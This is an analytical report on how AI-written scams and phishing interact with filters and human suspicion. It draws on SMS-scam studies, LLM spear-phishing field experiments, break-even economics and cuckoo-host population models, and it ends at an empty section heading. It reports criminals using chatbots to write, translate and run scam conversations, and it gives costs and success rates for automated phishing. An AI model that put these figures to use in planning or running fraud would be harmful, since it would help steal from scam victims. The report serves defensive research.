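# Will defenders adapt to cheap automated attacks? Population models of AI-driven scams and phishing

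## The question and the three possible outcomes

Social engineering means getting access or money by deceiving a person instead of breaking into a machine, and much of it arrives as messages. Phishing messages pose as a trusted sender to obtain a click, a password or a payment, and spear phishing tailors them to one recipient. A scam deceives the victim into handing over money or goods. A person used to have to spend time tailoring each message. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write and personalise such messages for very little money, in most languages, and can carry on the conversation that follows.

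The effect of cheap automated attacks on one recipient is fairly easy to study, but their effect on a whole society is harder to work out because attackers and defenders both react. Phone companies and email providers update the automatic filters that block or set aside messages before users see them. Recipients grow suspicious, and criminals change their wording or look for other targets. Harm could settle at a steady level (a stable equilibrium), keep growing because each rise speeds the next (runaway harm), or shrink because so many targets are protected that attacks stop being profitable (collective immunity). To tell these outcomes apart, we need to know what to count, and we can see most of that by following a single message.

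### One scam text, from sending to payment

In a fraud now common in Britain, a parent gets a text from an unknown number that begins "Hi mum" or "Hi dad". The sender pretends to be the parent's child and says their old phone is lost or broken. Agarwal, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *'Hey mum, I dropped my phone down the toilet'*, studied the scam by replying to such texts while posing as parents.

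The criminals send the texts from SIM boxes, devices that hold many SIM cards, and send hundreds or thousands of messages from each number. The phone network then filters every text. Agarwal, Harvey and Vasek (2024), in *A Comprehensive Categorization of SMS Scams*, obtained the records of one large UK network for the two months from mid-December 2023. Its filter blocked about 519,000 "Hi mum" texts and let 64,300 through, roughly 11% of the total.

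A delivered text works only if the recipient believes it is from their child. Many recipients have no children, or know their child is at home. In the researchers' sample conversation, the parent replies by asking whether this is John, which gives the scammer a name to use. The scammer says he dropped his phone and that this is his new number. In the next message he says he is stressed because his bank will not let him make a payment. In the third he says he urgently needs £1,765 and promises to pay it back. He asks for the money to be sent to a mule account, a bank account whose holder moves money for the criminals. Of 3,402 opening texts, 711 led to a conversation of this kind. Over three months the scammers named 582 different mule accounts and asked for more than £577,000, about £800 per conversation.

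The same team estimates that UK victims lose at least £2.3 million a year to this scam, or just under 3,000 payments of £800. Judging by its records, the one network carries around 3.5 million "Hi mum" texts a year, so perhaps one text in a thousand ends in a payment. This estimate is crude, because the true fraction is higher if victims lose more than the minimum and lower once texts on other networks are counted. Still, it gives a sense of how often an attack can fail and remain worth sending.

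Other scams get the money differently. The British consumer organisation Which? describes a fake delivery text that links to a copy of a courier's website and asks for a small fee. As the victim types the card number, each character appears on the scammer's screen. The victim also enters the bank's one-time passcode, believing it approves the small fee, and the scammer uses it to add the card to a digital wallet on his own phone. Criminals can rent a toolkit for this, known as Magic Cat, for just over £100 a week.

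AI can help scammers at each step. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT for what the company calls the ping (outreach), the zing (stirring emotion) and the sting (extracting money). Its members generated and translated chats with targets and forged passports and legal notices. Based on the scammers' own conversations, OpenAI thinks they may have dealt with hundreds of targets. The case is stronger evidence that criminals use AI at every step than that AI has let them work at great scale.

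### Volume, yield, losses and the cost of defending

This report separates four quantities that people often confuse. Attack volume is the number of attacks sent in a period. Yield is the fraction of those attacks that end in a gain for the attacker. Money lost is volume times yield times the average loss per success. The burden of defending covers running filters, the time people spend checking messages, and the genuine messages they miss because a filter or their own caution treated them as attacks (false alarms).

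These can move in opposite directions. Take an invented phone network whose scammers start using AI to write their texts, and whose engineers and customers respond:

| Per month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scam texts sent | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Share the filter lets through | 20% | 2% |
| Scam texts delivered | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Delivered texts that end in a payment | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
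| Victims who pay | 200 | 100 |
| Yield | 0.02% | 0.001% |
| Money lost, at £500 each | £100,000 | £50,000 |
| Cost of defending | £30,000 | £110,000 |

Volume has risen tenfold, but losses have halved because yield fell by a factor of twenty. Defending became more expensive, however. Suppose the filter cost £20,000 to run before and £60,000 after, and that its stricter settings now block 25,000 genuine messages instead of 5,000, each causing £2 of trouble. Losses and defence together then rise from £130,000 to £160,000, so the network's customers are worse off even though thieves take less from them. The scammers' income per text has dropped from ten pence to half a penny. An attack pays when yield times gain per success exceeds the cost per attack, and whether the scammers carry on depends on this break-even condition.

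Published figures often measure only one of the four quantities, and journalists then report it as another. Mobile UK, the trade body of the British mobile operators, reported that its members blocked 97 million scam texts in January 2026. This is a partial count of attack volume. A higher number next year could come from more scams or better filters, and in either case it would still be unclear whether customers lost more money.

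Surveys of exposure have a similar limit. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) reports that 41% of Americans face a scam attempt every day, while AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026) puts the share at 58%. Different wording may explain some of the difference, since the 58% includes online advertisements that people only suspected were scams. Far fewer people lose something to a scam than encounter one. In *State of Scams in The United States of America* (2026), a Global Anti-Scam Alliance survey of 3,110 adults, 82% had encountered a scam in the past year and 43% had interacted with a scammer, but 9% had lost money or data.

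The share of people who lose money after encountering a scam also varies from country to country. Houtti, Roy and colleagues (2024) questioned 8,369 people in 12 countries for *A Survey of Scam Exposure, Victimization, Types, Vectors, and Reporting*. On average, 15% of a country's internet users had lost money to a scam in the past year, from 7% in South Korea to 25% in South Africa. The researchers compared the share of people who had encountered a scam with the share of those people who then lost money, and found no correlation (ρ = 0.04, where 0 means none and 1 a perfect match). This is a weak test because it covers only 12 countries, and the 2024 figures are not a guide to current levels. But the result suggests that the number of scam attempts is a poor proxy for the number of losses.

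### Filters and suspicion

In the invented example, yield fell because the filter let fewer texts through and readers were fooled by fewer of those that arrived. Both changes raise the protected share, the fraction of targets on whom an attack fails, but they spread through a population in very different ways.

When an operator changes a filter rule, every customer on the network benefits, including those who have never heard of the scam. Mobile UK's *Protecting UK customers from mobile fraud* (2026) gives the example of EE, an operator that has been rolling out detection of "Hi Mum" and "Hi Dad" messages across its whole network. One rule can catch many texts. In the two months of records that the 2024 study examined, the filter sorted 3.58 million flagged texts into about 2,300 campaigns by sender and content, or around 1,500 texts per campaign. Scammers respond by altering the text, for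 instance by writing "Evr1" for the courier Evri. Some kinds of scam text get through far more often than "Hi mum" does, and about half of those impersonating phone companies reached their recipients. A filter that groups similar texts may also catch fewer texts with each rule if AI words every text differently.

In several countries, customers can report a suspicious text by forwarding it to 7726 (SPAM on a keypad), and operators use the reports to help update their rules. The reports are noisy. Agarwal, Suarez-Tangil and Vasek (2025), in *An Overview of 7726 User Reports*, examined four months of them from one UK operator, containing 530,555 different texts. They classed 40% of the texts as scams and 35% as spam, meaning unwanted marketing. The rest included genuine messages, such as one-time passcodes sent to the wrong number.

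Nobody can update suspicion in this way. Each person has to acquire it, from a near miss, a warning or a relative's bad experience, and can forget it again. Every year also brings new phone owners who have learned nothing yet. A bank or a government can send everyone the same warning, but it cannot make everyone read it or remember it when a scam text arrives. But suspicion can work where network scanning cannot. Phone networks can scan ordinary SMS texts, but not messages on Apple's iMessage or on RCS, the newer standard that Google uses, because both are encrypted. Which? reports that scammers have noticed this. A parent who always rings the child's old number before paying is safe on all of these channels.

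### What a population model is

A population model is a way to work out where all this reacting leads. It does not follow individuals. It tracks the shares of attackers and of targets that use each strategy (the share of scammers who send "Hi mum" texts, say, or the share of parents who ring back before paying) and gives rules for how those shares change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) sets out the best-known rule, the replicator dynamics. If a share *p* of a population uses a strategy that earns *W*, and the population as a whole earns *W̄* on average, then the share in the next period is

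*p′* = *p* × *W* / *W̄*

Suppose one scammer in five sends "Hi mum" texts and earns one and a half times the average. Under the rule, their share grows from 20% to 30%. The rule comes from biology, where successful organisms leave more offspring, but it works equally well for people who copy whatever pays. Changes in *W* create feedback. As more scammers send "Hi mum" texts, networks and parents learn to recognise them, and the earnings drop.

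Once the rules are set, we can ask at what values the shares stop changing, and whether they return to those values after a disturbance. Some of these resting points are unstable. In a society where everyone trusts every text and nobody sends scams, nothing changes until somebody tries a scam. It makes a lot of money, others copy it, and the society does not return to its original state.

The answer can depend heavily on seemingly minor assumptions. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026) simulates AI-assisted agents that choose whether to attack and whether to defend, and that tend to copy agents who do better. It compares two versions that differ only in who meets whom. When any agent can meet any other, attack and defence coexist under a broad range of conditions. When each agent deals only with its four neighbours on a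 grid, defenders form clusters and defence wins far more often. The result does not carry over directly to scams, because agents that can both attack and defend are more like rival states or companies than like scammers and parents.

### How to tell the outcomes apart

A stable equilibrium is a steady level of attack and harm to which the system returns after a disturbance. Flat losses are weak evidence of one, because they may only mean that nothing has disturbed the system yet. Better evidence would be losses that moved after a shock, such as a new trick or a police raid on a large gang, and then returned to their earlier level. The steady level can be high, and it can change. If AI makes attacks permanently cheaper, losses may climb for some years and then settle at a new level.

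Runaway harm is harm that keeps growing because each increase speeds up the next. If *H* is the harm per month, the simplest form is d*H*/d*t* = *rH* with *r* above zero, which doubles *H* at regular intervals. There is some evidence that scams help scammers run more scams. The consumer group Which? describes an experiment in which Sharad Agarwal, of University College London, gave scammers card numbers with false expiry dates and watched what they tried to buy. The items included SIM cards and VPN services (which hide a user's location), both useful for further scams. The experiment does not show how strong this effect is.

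A temporary surge begins when a new kind of attack appears and filters miss it. Losses keep doubling until defenders catch up, and the time this takes is called the adaptation lag. During the lag, we can't tell a surge from runaway harm from the loss figures. If losses keep growing for several times the usual lag, a surge becomes a poor explanation.

Growth can also stop because the victims or their money run out. In the textbook form, d*H*/d*t* = *rH*(1 − *H*/*K*), where *K* is the most that scammers could ever take in a month. When *H* is 5% of *K*, growth is only 5% slower than in the runaway case, too small a difference to spot in real data. Later the curve flattens and resembles an equilibrium, although nobody has become any better at defending. One can check by comparing earlier victims with people whom scammers have only just begun to reach. If the new targets fall for the attacks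 as often as the earlier victims did, exhaustion stopped the growth. Because money is finite, any real runaway would have to end this way if nothing else stopped it. The term "runaway" therefore fits only the period in which each rise still speeds the next.

Collective immunity is a state in which so many targets are protected that attacks die out or become unprofitable, which also shields the unprotected. If losses fall only among people with good filters, the filters work but there is no collective immunity. Under collective immunity, the gangs give up, volume drops, and a pensioner on a badly filtered network gets fewer scam texts too. The drop has to hold across channels, because attackers may have moved from a defended channel to a less defended one (displacement). A count of SMS scams alone could fall while the same gangs carried on over RCS. The invented phone network does not have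 collective immunity either. Its losses halved, but anyone there without a working filter now receives ten times as many scam texts as before.

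## When an attack pays

The number of people who must be protected to reach collective immunity depends on what an attack costs, how often it works and how much it brings in.

### The break-even threshold

Suppose a scammer pays *c* to reach each target. A share *p* of the targets is protected. The rest are not certain to lose anything, since many of them are busy or have no account with the bank that the message names. Let *s* be the success rate among these unprotected targets and *v* the gain from each success. The yield is then (1 − *p*) × *s*, and the attack pays when

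(1 − *p*) × *s* × *v* > *c*

Solving for *p* gives the protected share at which the scammer only breaks even:

*p*\* = 1 − *c* / (*s* × *v*)

Suppose a scammer fools one in a thousand unprotected targets (*s* = 0.1%), gains $500 each time and pays 3 cents per message. A message to an unprotected target brings in 50 cents on average. Three cents is 6% of that, so the scammer breaks even when 94% of targets are protected (*p*\* = 94%). If the cost falls to 0.3 cents, *p*\* rises to 99.4%.

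The two thresholds look close together, but the second is much harder to reach. Society can tolerate an unprotected share of *c*/(*s* × *v*), which shrinks in proportion to the cost of a message. When messages become ten times cheaper, nine in ten of the people who could safely have stayed unprotected now need protection, and they are probably the hardest to reach. (Herd immunity in epidemics has a threshold of the same form, with *s* × *v*/*c* in place of the reproduction number.)

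Average protection of 94% is also not enough if scammers can tell who is unprotected. Suppose 90% of people use providers whose filters protect 99% of customers, and the other 10% use a provider that protects only 49%. The average is 94%, yet a scammer who writes only to the weak provider's customers earns about 25 cents for each message that costs 3 cents to send. The threshold has to hold in every group that scammers can pick out, and against the scammers with the lowest costs.

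The British "Hi mum" scam seems to be far from its threshold. Victims' estimated yearly losses, divided by the number of scam texts on one network, come to about 66p per text, even though the filter lets through only about 11% of them. Other networks carry the scam too, so the true figure may be lower. But even at a third of that, a scammer who pays 3p per text would still make money until the filter let through only about 1.5%.

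### Messages were cheap before AI

Bulk email cost next to nothing long before language models. *The Economics of Spam* (Reiley and Rao, 2012) compares how often spam, direct mail, telemarketing and display advertising must each produce a sale to cover their costs, assuming $50 of profit per sale. Spam sent through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, needed the fewest sales, about one per two million deliveries, which implies a cost of roughly a four-hundredth of a cent per delivery. The figures are more than a decade old and describe the sale of goods, but the calculation is the same for theft. At that cost, the invented scammer above would profit unless at least 99.995% of targets were protected.

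A personalised AI message at 3 cents costs about 1,200 times as much as a botnet delivery did, but AI has made tailored messages cheap, when they used to require a person's time. Whether this changes the economics depends on how many more people a tailored message fools.

### What personalising a message adds

The best evidence comes from *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026), a field experiment on 7,741 university employees at the Technical University of Braunschweig. An earlier test of fully automated spear phishing, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), had 101 participants.

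The researchers searched the web for each employee's email address and found public information on 4,010 people. Language models used this information to write messages to 3,310 of them. A senior researcher wrote messages by hand to another 100, using the same kind of material and spending seven minutes on each. The remaining employees received a generic message, either a password notice written by people or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Anyone who clicked the link saw a page explaining that it was a training exercise.

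| Message | Sent | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 4,331 | 144 | 3.9% |
| AI-personalised | 3,310 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Human-personalised | 100 | 24 | 24.2% |

In the first and last rows, the researchers divided clicks by messages delivered, but in the middle row they divided by messages sent. Dividing by messages delivered gives an AI rate of 10.4%, so the inconsistency makes little difference.

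They put the cost of AI personalisation at about 3 cents per message, based on $20 of web searches and about $100 for 50 hours on a rented graphics processor, spread over 4,010 messages. Their introduction instead gives $150 for 3,310 people, or 4.5 cents each, without explaining the difference. The itemised figure seems safer to use. Neither figure includes the cost of sending the messages or building the system.

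Relative to a generic message that costs nothing to write, the AI version gained 6.1 clicks per hundred messages. At 3 cents a message, each extra click cost about 49 cents (74 cents using the higher cost figure). This probably overstates the benefit of personalisation, because the two groups contained different people, and employees with public information clicked more often on any message. As a check, 600 of these employees received generic messages, and 6.0% clicked on the AI-written one and 4.7% on the human-written one. Against this fairer baseline, personalisation almost doubled the click rate, and each extra click cost about 65 cents. The baseline rests on only 32 clicks, so the true gain could be noticeably larger or smaller.

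Personalisation also worked unevenly. Among the third of people with the most public information, 6.3% clicked on the AI-personalised message, barely more than the 5.6% and 5.3% who clicked on the generic ones. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased long profiles instead of using specific details from them, which made the messages vaguer.

The university put the sending server on its filter's list of trusted senders, so the click rates measure only how people responded, without the filter's protection. When the researchers did expose the messages to the university's commercial filter, it flagged only 1 of 3,949, although nobody had yet reported the campaign. The researchers note that their repeated sender names would have been enough to identify the campaign once somebody looked for them.

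The click rates may understate yield because the university had warned everyone a week earlier that a phishing exercise was coming and had run similar exercises before, which probably made people more careful. They may also overstate it because not every click leads to a loss. If one click in a hundred led to a theft, an extra victim would cost the attacker about $65 at the fairer rate, still well below a gain of $500.

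Each human-written message took about seven minutes. If we assume the researcher's time is worth $20 an hour, each message cost $2.33 and each click nearly $10. With AI, a click cost about 30 cents. A spear phisher can now profitably target people whose clicks are worth only a dollar or two, which was too little to cover the cost when a person wrote the messages.

The extra clicks matter most to a scammer with a limited list of targets, such as the staff of one university. A scammer who will target anyone could get more clicks for the same money by sending generic messages to more people, at least until filters recognise the repeated messages.

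### Why scammers screened out the wary

In many scams the first message is the cheap part, and the expense begins when somebody answers. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, built a theory of scams on this fact. An "attack" in his model is the conversation with a person who has replied. Each one costs *C*, and a share *d* of the population is viable, meaning that they would end up paying and leave the scammer a net gain of *G*. Attacking everyone pays when

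*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

This is the same condition as before, since *G* + *C* is the gain before costs (*v*) and *d* is the yield. If 1% of people are viable, the net gain has to be 99 times the cost of a conversation for the attack to break even.

A scammer who can't meet this condition can still make money by choosing whom to talk to. In one of Herley's examples, the gain is nine times the cost, and the scammer can score people in a way that ranks a viable target above a non-viable one 90% of the time. When 10% of people are viable, his best strategy reaches 82% of them. When only 1% are viable, it reaches 34%, because pursuing the rest would mean too many wasted conversations. A tenfold drop in viable people therefore cuts the number of victims 24-fold. So when conversation is expensive, protecting some people also partly protects the others, well before attacks become unprofitable.

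This is how Herley explains the absurd letters about West African millions. The wording scores recipients for the scammer, because anyone who has heard of the scam or would consult a sensible relative deletes the letter, and the few who reply are unusually likely to pay. A more believable letter would attract more replies and more victims but lower profits, because the scammer would spend most of his time on people who back out at the last step.

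His direct evidence is thin. In an online catalogue of scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named other West African countries. These counts don't show why scammers name those places, and they could be copying old templates. People are also more likely to report an absurd letter than a subtle one they never recognised as a scam, so the catalogue may exaggerate how common absurd letters are. The logic of his argument is stronger than this evidence, and it makes a clear prediction about what happens when conversation becomes cheap.

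In an invented example of the reversal, a scammer can send a million copies of either an absurd letter or a believable one. The absurd letter gets 100 replies and 10 payments, and the believable one gets 2,000 replies and 30 payments. Each payment is $1,000.

| Cost of each conversation | Profit, absurd letter | Profit, believable letter |
|---|---|---|
| $50 (a person) | $5,000 | −$70,000 |
| $0.50 (AI) | $9,950 | $29,000 |

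With human labour only the absurd letter is worth sending, but with AI the believable letter earns more, and three times as many people lose money. Herley allowed for this case, writing that a scammer has little reason for restraint when wasted attempts cost nothing, as with spam. Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, applied the point to chatbots, which let one scammer run thousands of cons in parallel. In *LLMs and Phishing*, the version on Schneier's blog, they add that a subtler scam has a larger pool of potential victims.

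### What a conversation costs now

Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, measured the cost of running an automated scam. She had ten language models play a seller who offers free garden furniture and asks for a $70 delivery fee, or half of it, in advance. The same model played the buyer. The 1,200 conversations cost $18.12 in total, or about 1.5 cents each and 2.5 cents per payment. A real scammer would pay only for the seller's side, which cost less than half a cent per payment with four of the models.

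The simulated buyers were easy to persuade, and 61% of the conversations ended in a payment. Real people are unlikely to pay that often. But even if they paid a hundred times less often, the attack would cost about $2.50 per payment, and the fee is at least $35.

These conversations were short, however, and a typical payment came on the third turn. Romance-baiting, in which criminals build a friendship or romance by text and then steer the victim towards a fake investment, takes weeks. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people from the compounds in Southeast Asia where gangs run such scams, many of them trafficked there and forced to work. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did nothing but find targets and win their trust, mostly by following scripts. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards described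 using ChatGPT every day to translate and polish messages that a person then sent. None reported a scam that AI ran from start to finish, and the reason they gave was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than AI models.

That was the position in 2024 and 2025, though it may not have lasted, given Squire's prices a year later. The comparison is still a useful warning that AI saves less for gangs that use forced labor, because they pay far less for conversation than the $20 an hour assumed above.

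AI may still attract attackers if it persuades better. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers chat for a week with two partners, a trained person and an AI posing as a person. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of volunteers (roughly ten) and the person with 18% (roughly four). The human partners were not experienced scammers, and installing an app is a much smaller step than sending someone your savings.

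The gangs also still screen their targets. Workers ask about age, job and investment experience in the first few chats, and drop people who have little money or keep raising doubts. Senior staff take over the rest and extract the money themselves, because a mistake at that point wastes weeks of work. If AI takes over the earlier stages, it can talk to everybody, so the first message would no longer need to be absurd, and screening would instead protect the time of these few specialists.

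### Accounts, identities and arrest

Some costs have little to do with conversation. Squire points out that her scam would also need a real listing on a marketplace, an account that survives the site's moderators and a way to move the money. Romance scammers often buy identity documents to set up their profiles, at $70 to $100 each according to Gressel and colleagues. If a profile at $85 reaches 1,000 people before the platform deletes it, the identity adds 8.5 cents per target, nearly three times the cost of the personalised message. Platforms can raise this cost by deleting fake profiles sooner.

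The risk of arrest adds much less to a scammer's costs. Herley treats it as negligible, and Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 0.05% of romance-baiting perpetrators are ever caught. A scammer who would pay a million dollars to stay out of prison should therefore count the risk as a cost of at most $500 over his whole career. Replacing compounds full of workers with software would also reduce the risk, because the compounds are easier for the police to find.

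The cost of receiving the money is harder to reduce. The "Hi mum" scammers used hundreds of different mule accounts, which suggests that they use them up quickly. Defenders can make them do so faster with decoys, which are programs that pose as victims until the scammer reveals an account that a bank can then close. Herley proposed something similar in 2012, mainly to waste scammers' time. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models the idea with AI on both sides. In its simulations, the scammer's average earnings turned negative once decoys made up 55% to 60% of his contacts.

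The researchers assumed most of the model's values, so that threshold is not a forecast. They set the cost of each turn with a decoy at a twentieth of what a successful payment earns, so ten turns cost half that amount. At Squire's prices, a whole conversation costs far less than 1% of that amount. Decoys would then have to hurt attackers mainly by exposing their accounts, and the share of decoys needed could be much higher.

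All these costs fit into the break-even condition. Let *r* be the share of unprotected targets who reply, *k* the cost of each conversation and *m* the cost of collecting each payment, including the mule's cut and the replacement of closed accounts. Then

*p*\* = 1 − *c* / (*s* × (*v* − *m*) − *r* × *k*)

The table uses the same invented scammer as before, who fools one unprotected target in a thousand and takes $500 from each victim, and an assumed reply rate of 2% among unprotected targets.

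| Other costs | Threshold at 3 cents a message | Threshold at 0.3 cents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 99.4% |
| A person handles replies, $20 each | 70% | 97% |
| AI handles replies, 2 cents each | 94% | 99.4% |
| AI handles replies, and collecting each payment costs $250 | 88% | 98.8% |

If a person answers the replies, the scammer gives up once 70% of people are protected. Replacing that person with AI raises the threshold to 94%, even at the same price per message. Making conversations cheaper can therefore matter as much as making messages cheaper, particularly for scams where many people reply and few pay.

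The cost of collecting payments helps defenders, and it does not depend on filters or on targets being suspicious. If banks closed mule accounts so fast that collecting each $500 cost the scammer $475, a 3-cent message would lose money even if nobody were protected.

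## Arms races between hosts and parasites

The break-even calculation uses a fixed protected share, but that share changes as attackers and defenders react to each other. Biologists have studied this kind of mutual adjustment, which they call coevolution, for decades in animals that live by deceiving others. A change in one species alters which traits are useful to another, and the other's response alters which traits are useful to the first.

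The common cuckoo is the standard example of an arms race between host and parasite. The female lays her egg in the nest of another species. Her chick pushes out the host's own eggs and nestlings, so a host that accepts the egg loses its whole brood. Many hosts have learned or evolved to throw out eggs that look wrong, and many cuckoos lay eggs that closely resemble the host's. Like the target of a scam, a host can err by accepting a fake or by discarding something genuine.

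### The Red Queen and the life-dinner principle

In 1973 the American biologist Leigh Van Valen published fossil evidence that a species' chance of dying out does not depend on how long it has already existed. Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*, writes this as a law of decay. Of *N*₀ species in a group, the number left after *t* million years is

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × e^(−λ*t*)

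where the extinction rate λ stays the same throughout. This is odd, because adaptation ought to make later species harder to wipe out. Van Valen's explanation was that a large part of any species' environment consists of other species, which are adapting too. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she must run just to stay where she is.

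Palaeontologists still dispute whether extinction rates are constant, and some think climate and geology matter more over long periods. The Red Queen idea has done better at explaining how pairs of species interact over short periods. Solé's best example is a water flea and a bacterium that infects it, where the data fit a pattern in which each type does worse as it becomes common. For scams, a Red Queen contest would mean that tricks and filters both improve every year while the yield stays the same. Harm would be stable, but everyone would spend more to keep it there.

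An arms race can also favor one side. In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), the biologists Dawkins and Krebs described how adaptation and counter-adaptation can escalate out of control, and proposed the life-dinner principle as one explanation for why one side gains the advantage. The rabbit runs faster than the fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. A rabbit that is caught leaves no more offspring, while a fox that fails can hunt again, so natural selection for speed acts more strongly on rabbits.

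With parasites, the attacker often has the advantage. Frozen Evolution's *Life-dinner principle* points out that a parasite that loses to its host usually dies, while a host that loses usually just has fewer offspring. A rejected cuckoo egg is lost, whereas a deceived host loses one season's brood, and most hosts never meet a cuckoo. But this advantage depends on how common cuckoos are, and cuckoos become more common when hosts do not defend themselves. We therefore can't predict the outcome from the principle without a model of both populations.

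### A minimal model

Let *p* be the share of host pairs that reject foreign eggs, which corresponds to the protected share of targets in a scam. Let *x* be the chance that a cuckoo lays in a given nest. A pair that accepts every egg raises a brood only if no cuckoo comes, so on average it raises 1 − *x* of a brood. Assume that a rejecting pair always spots the cuckoo's egg but sometimes breaks or throws out its own, and so loses a fraction *b* of its brood whether a cuckoo comes or not. It raises 1 − *b*. Under the replicator rule, the share of rejecters in the next generation is

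*p′* = *p* × (1 − *b*) / [*p* × (1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *x*)]

This is larger than *p* exactly when *x* > *b*, so defence spreads when the chance of an attack is greater than the cost of defending.

The cuckoos need a rule too. Suppose a fraction *m* of adult cuckoos die each year, and a cuckoo would leave *R* successors over her lifetime if every nest accepted her eggs. As long as cuckoos are scarce enough that two rarely pick the same nest,

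*x′* = *x* × [1 − *m* + *m* × *R* × (1 − *p*)]

Cuckoos increase when *R* × (1 − *p*) is above 1, or equivalently when *p* is below 1 − 1/*R*. The scammer's break-even threshold has the same form.

Suppose the defence cost is 5% and *R* is 4, so that cuckoos increase until 75% of pairs reject. If something else, such as a shortage of nests, keeps cuckoos out of at least 95% of nests, rejecters do worse than accepters and defence stays rare. Otherwise cuckoos come to visit more than 5% of nests, and rejecters begin to spread. Cuckoos are most numerous when rejecters reach 75%, so rejecters keep spreading and cuckoos decline. Once cuckoos visit fewer than 5% of nests, the cost of defending outweighs the benefit and the share of rejecters shrinks. When it drops below 75%, cuckoos recover and the cycle starts again. Nothing in this simple model damps the cycles. If half the cuckoos die each year,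 small cycles take about 45 years.

The two populations circle around a resting point where *x* = *b* and *p* = 1 − 1/*R*. The hosts' losses from defending themselves determine how often cuckoos attack, and the cuckoos' productivity determines what share of hosts defend themselves. There, accepters lose 5% of their broods to cuckoos and rejecters lose 5% to their own mistakes. Individual defence has reduced the number of cuckoos, but no host is better off than if every host rejected and lost 5% to mistakes.

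### The cuckoo and the magpie

*A Mathematical Model of the Evolution of Host Defensive Behavior* (Takasu, Kawasaki and colleagues, 1993) gives a fuller version that tracks the numbers of both species. One gene determines whether a host bird rejects foreign eggs, and a pair rejects them if either partner would. Only one cuckoo chick survives in a nest, however many cuckoos lay there, which helps to damp the swings.

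The outcome depends on the average number of nests a cuckoo would use in a season if cuckoos were rare, which is her skill at finding nests (*a*) multiplied by the number of hosts the area can support (*K*). In the researchers' example, half of adult cuckoos die each year and 15% of accepted eggs produce an adult the following season, so a cuckoo needs about 3.3 nests a season to replace herself. The table applies their formulas to these values, first with their 5% cost of rejection and then with 20%.

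| Nests per cuckoo per season | Rejection costs 5% | Rejection costs 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.3 | Cuckoos die out | Cuckoos die out |
| 3.3 to 4.1 | Cuckoos persist, rejection does not spread | Cuckoos persist, rejection does not spread |
| 4.1 to 12.4 | Cuckoos persist, some pairs reject | Cuckoos persist, rejection does not spread |
| Above 12.4 | Cuckoos persist, some pairs reject | Cuckoos persist, some pairs reject |

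If rejection does not spread among hosts, cuckoo and host numbers may settle or keep rising and falling together. If it does spread, both settle at steady levels.

The example uses a value of 11.2 nests. Without any defence, the formulas predict that cuckoos occupy about 19% of nests at equilibrium and that the host population falls to a third of its original size. With a 5% cost of rejection, rejection spreads until about 60% of pairs reject. Cuckoos then raise chicks in fewer than 2% of nests, and the hosts recover most of their numbers. With a 20% cost, the hosts would keep losing 19% of their broods indefinitely, because rejecting would cost slightly more than being deceived. The researchers chose 5% provisionally because they had few measurements of the real cost, and the result is clearly sensitive to it.

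In this model, the cuckoos always die out if defending does not lower a host's fitness. If defending lowers fitness at all, collective immunity is impossible, because hosts stop gaining from rejection before the last cuckoo is gone.

If cuckoos become twice as good at finding nests, the formulas predict that the share of pairs that reject rises from 63% to about 81%, while the number of cuckoos and the share of nests in which they succeed both halve. The average host still loses 5%, but more of the loss now comes from defending. If AI only let scammers reach more people, the cuckoo model would suggest more defence and no lasting rise in the total burden. Better imitation, however, makes genuine and fake harder to tell apart, so defenders lose more by defending and the total burden rises.

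The model in *Modeling the population dynamics of a cuckoo-host association* (Takasu, Kawasaki and colleagues, 1993) grew out of events in Nagano Prefecture, Japan. Sixty years before the paper, cuckoos there mainly used the Siberian meadow bunting as a host. By the 1990s they rarely did and had moved to the azure-winged magpie, which at first rejected none of their eggs. The share of magpie nests with cuckoo eggs rose from zero to nearly 80% in some places. The magpies then began to reject cuckoo eggs, 34.7% of them in Nagano city after about 15 years of parasitism and 41.7% at Azumino after about 20.

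This fits the early part of the model's path, but the magpies were still changing, so we can't tell whether the later part is right. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2014) argue in *Egg color variation, but not egg rejection behavior, changes* that such a rise is too fast for genetic change and that the birds probably learned from each other. Takasu (1999) argues in *The role of theoretical models* that the mixture of accepters and rejecters should survive even if hosts learn, provided they reject only when rejecting benefits them.

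Takasu also uses the model to take a side in a dispute about why some hosts do not defend themselves. Some ornithologists think these hosts have not had time to evolve a defence, while others think they have reached a balance in which defending would do them more harm than good. If lack of time were the only reason, the level of defence should be unrelated to how much defending harms the host. Takasu notes that species that reject parasitic eggs tend to be larger, and larger birds may find it easier to remove an egg, but he says the measurements are too few to settle the matter. People who ignore scam warnings could likewise be doing so for either reason. They may not have learned yet, or they may have decided, not unreasonably, that checking every message takes more trouble than it saves.

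### Varied eggs, retaliation and surrender

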